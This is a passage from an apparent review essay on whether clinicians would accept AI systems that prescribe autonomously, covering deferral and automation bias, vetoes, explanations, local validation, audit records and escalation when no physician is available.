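LaRocco and colleagues argue that the AI should make no recommendation for an unfamiliar patient, because it would have no sound basis for one and a clinician might follow it anyway. Nearly half the prescribers agreed, but more than a third wanted to see options with confidence values, which would be especially unreliable for such a patient.

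Real patients often combine the two kinds, as LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge. The third patient's case also has the simpler problem of missing information. The nurse may be able to find out whether he is bleeding, so the most useful thing the system could do is prompt her to check.

Yang and Wu's experiment suggests that asking useful questions is difficult for an AI system. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it chose which additional fact to see, compared with 57% when it received one at random, although this difference may be due to chance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate when it chose (65% right, compared with 67%). Letting a system question the nurse could therefore make it more likely to act without making its decisions more accurate.

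### What deferral does to the clinician

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians decide as if there were no AI when an AI defers to them, as developers often assume. The study included 259 US clinicians, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. Each chose treatments for nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all its predictions, including wrong ones. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

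The results for the conditions that the AI got wrong, or would have withheld, were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed a treatment the patient needed | Gave a treatment the patient did not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI showed its wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. This is a problem for the prescribers who want no recommendation for unfamiliar patients, because omitting a recommendation may still influence what they decide. However, the AI in this experiment still showed its other predictions, which may have drawn attention away from the missing ones. A system that escalated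 the whole case might not have the same effect.

### The power to veto

A nurse practitioner at Emory told Darla and colleagues that staff should be able to override a supportive tool, and *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* recommends that AI advice to remote physicians be easy to override. The authority to override a system may not be enough. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, says that those who oversee a system also need the technical means to change it or switch it off.

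A veto can mean approving each order in advance, which rules out delegation, or being able to stop an order later, which is compatible with A3. Many clinicians may not be satisfied with only being able to stop orders, since all but one of the Emory interviewees preferred approving a fluid change to cancelling one. A clinician interviewed by Abu Assab and colleagues in Jordan was comfortable with AI flagging an abnormal heart tracing but not with it choosing a drug, saying that prescribing closes the conversation that flagging creates.

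A delay could allow time for discussion before some decisions take effect. If the AI's potassium order took effect 20 minutes after the nurse and the covering physician received it, either could cancel it first, and the wait would do the first patient very little harm. The third patient's blood pressure needs treatment sooner than that. Clinicians could usually veto his norepinephrine only by stopping it after it had started, when it might already have hidden a haemorrhage.

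### Reasons that staff can check

All 57 clinicians in the Emory survey rated transparency important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify.

How much explanation clinicians need depends on the decision and on their seniority. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for a complex explanation when AI suggests moving a patient to another bed than when it helps diagnose pneumonia. Another thought junior staff, who cover most nights, needed explanations more than senior staff did.

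For the first patient, a useful explanation would list his potassium level, his kidney results, his urine output, any potassium already in his drip, and the line of the protocol that sets the dose. The nurse could check all of this within minutes. An explanation of the norepinephrine order might include "no sign of bleeding", which could mean that somebody had checked for bleeding or that nobody had recorded anything about it.

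The experiment by Yan and colleagues showed that a convincing explanation can still support a wrong order. An AI expert interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* argued that clinicians really care about clinical evidence that a tool works. Clinicians accept many drugs on that basis without fully understanding how they work. But a nurse cannot tell from good average results whether a particular order suits her patient, so she needs an explanation as well as the evidence.

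Clinicians may want an alert to explain its reasons without mentioning AI. Seven of the 11 Emory interviewees preferred an alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the evidence, and eight preferred one that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. The alerts differed in several ways, so the reason for each preference is uncertain. Leaving out the AI label might be harmless for advice that a physician will review, but on an order that no physician has seen, it could lead the nurse to assume that one had.

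### Testing in the local hospital

In the AMA survey, 88% of US physicians said validation of a tool's safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was important for adopting it. Clinicians interviewed in Northern Ireland for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* also wanted to know how well a system performs.

Some clinicians want proof that AI works in their own hospital. A Jordanian cardiologist said AI would have to be proven "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease colleague warned that antibiotic advice based on American data could be wrong in Jordan, where different bacteria are resistant. A pharmacist pointed out that many patients there take herbal remedies without telling anyone, so a system could miss a dangerous interaction. A senior oncology nurse would rely on the hospital's judgment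 because, she said, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm."

Hospitals may have to test AI tools with little help. One of the Finnish doctors in *Bridging perspectives* had worked on an AI project in which the hospital was responsible for testing and the company gave no support. Another said that the real performance of AI tools never matches the marketing.

A hospital could begin by running a system silently, comparing its orders with what staff did and how patients fared. Even if the system makes no serious errors in n cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To show that serious errors occur less than once in 1,000 orders, the hospital would need about 3,000 orders without a serious error. If the Utah pilot's first 250 reviewed renewals for a group of medicines contained no errors, the true error rate could still be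 as high as 1.2%.

A large hospital could collect 3,000 potassium orders fairly quickly. It would probably wait many years for 3,000 patients who needed norepinephrine on an ordinary ward when no physician was free, and by then the developer would have replaced the model. Local testing is therefore most practical for minor decisions, even though errors in major decisions do more harm.

### Training and a record for audit

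In the AMA survey, 92% of physicians wanted more AI training. More than a quarter had received none, and only 11% of those with some training reported having had a lot. Among the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier. The Emory interviewees preferred learning from specially trained colleagues over taking online courses. Only 14% of physicians in the AMA survey wanted AI companies to train them.

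Training may not fix the problems that clinicians worry about. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled physicians even though they had taken a course on AI. Experience may help more. Jabbour and colleagues found that when the AI deferred, clinicians who had never used such tools missed more of the treatments patients needed than they had without AI, an increase of 13 percentage points. For experienced users, the increase was only 2 points. However, the researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group included more physicians and older clinicians.

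Staff would also have to practise stopping an autonomous system and working without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* warns that heavy reliance on AI could leave physicians helpless when it breaks down.

The evidence that clinicians want a record of each decision is less direct. LaRocco and colleagues argue that safe AI prescribing requires both performance figures published when a product is released and a record of how it reached each decision, but they did not ask the prescribers about such records. The closest evidence comes from the AMA survey, in which physicians ranked monitoring after release, which includes audits, second only to clear liability rules.

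For a potassium order, the record could contain the results the system used, its confidence, the software version, what the nurse did and the next potassium result. After enough orders, the hospital could check for itself whether the system's confidence matched its accuracy. If only 95% of the orders given 98% confidence had been right, the hospital could raise the confidence threshold or switch the system off. This audit can protect later patients, but not a patient whose order was already wrong.

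### When nobody can take the case

LaRocco and colleagues asked prescribers to imagine an AI that escalates a case "for your review". On a ward at 3 a.m., nobody would be reading the review queue. Escalation would prevent a wrong order, but the patient would wait just as long as without the AI.

The cases left waiting would also be the difficult ones, since the system would handle the rest. But if the AI handled 800 of 1,000 potassium orders by itself, the covering physician would get fewer calls and might be easier to reach about a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

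If nobody answers an escalation in time, a hospital could have the system contact a remote physician, take a default action, or ask the nurse for confirmation. Researchers do not seem to have asked clinicians which of these they would accept.

| | Low potassium | Blood pressure tablet | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote physician | Can decide from recent results | Can decide easily | Can decide, but depends on what the nurse finds |
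| Default action | Give nothing yet, repeat the test and monitor the heart | Skip one dose and measure again | None is clearly safe |
| Nurse's confirmation | Enough if a standing order covers the dose | Usually enough to withhold one dose | Can reveal bleeding, but cannot authorise the drug |

A remote physician comes closest to what clinicians say they want, because someone with the training and authority to prescribe still makes the decision. But the hospital has to guarantee that this person will answer, and an on-call surgeon may be operating and unable to answer. A shared service covering several hospitals might be more reliable.

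Default actions suit decisions where doing nothing is the cautious choice, as it is for potassium but not for norepinephrine. For the third patient, the best default may be to call more people, such as a critical care team at another hospital. The deadline should also depend on the decision, perhaps hours for potassium and minutes for blood pressure.

The nurse is the only one of the three who can look at the patient, so her answers could resolve some cases in which the system only lacked information. But she could also misread the escalation. If the screen shows only that the system has deferred, she may take this as mild reassurance, as the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues perhaps did. That study included nurse practitioners but no other nurses. It would be safer to tell her that the patient still needs a decision and that nobody has made one.

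### How much autonomy would remain

LaRocco and colleagues argue that meeting their conditions "collapses much of what 'autonomy' conventionally means". They think such an AI resembles heavily supervised decision support, because it must stop when its confidence is low, involve clinicians according to the type of uncertainty and show its reasoning.

Of the conditions that clinicians name, only a veto in the form of prior approval would end delegation. Explanations and records can accompany an order that nobody has approved, and testing and training take place beforehand. Escalation removes autonomy only in cases below the threshold, so the calibrated system in the example still issues 800 of its 1,000 potassium orders without approval.

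The argument is stronger for norepinephrine. When a patient's blood pressure falls without explanation, a well-calibrated system should rarely be able to rule out bleeding with high confidence, so it would pass most such cases to a physician. It would therefore seldom act alone on the decision where waiting does the most harm.

LaRocco and colleagues may also mean a broader kind of autonomy, since they criticise the bill in Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber. A system limited to tested decisions and a threshold set by others has much less freedom than a human prescriber. But it can still act alone within those limits, which is what matters for a patient with no physician.

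### Necessary conditions and sufficient ones

LaRocco and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for clinicians to adopt AI prescribing. The evidence that escalation is necessary is fairly good, because another 17% of the prescribers chose the second-strongest answer about it.

The evidence for "not sufficient" is weaker than it looks because the survey measured support for AI prescribing only before it introduced escalation. It therefore cannot show how many prescribers would come to support a calibrated system.

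In the AMA survey, a majority of physicians rated 19 of 21 features as important for adopting AI. Because they rated nearly every feature as important, the ratings do not show which one, if any, would change a physician's mind.

*Bridging perspectives* interviewed four doctors in late 2024, and they were split over full automation. Their reasons suggest that the conditions would work for some clinicians but not others. One accepted full automation if staff gave feedback to help develop the application. Another insisted that AI cannot make a decision if clinicians cannot follow its logic. Better explanations might meet that objection, but the same doctor also thought human brains were much better suited to making decisions.

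*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of mental health clinicians and found a similar mixture. These clinicians wanted training, clear rules, human oversight and continuing evaluation, and they were more cautious when AI acted more autonomously or influenced riskier decisions. Some of their caution came from a belief that therapy depends on empathy and human contact. Better calibration would not answer that objection, but the objection is a weak reason to keep AI from ordering potassium.
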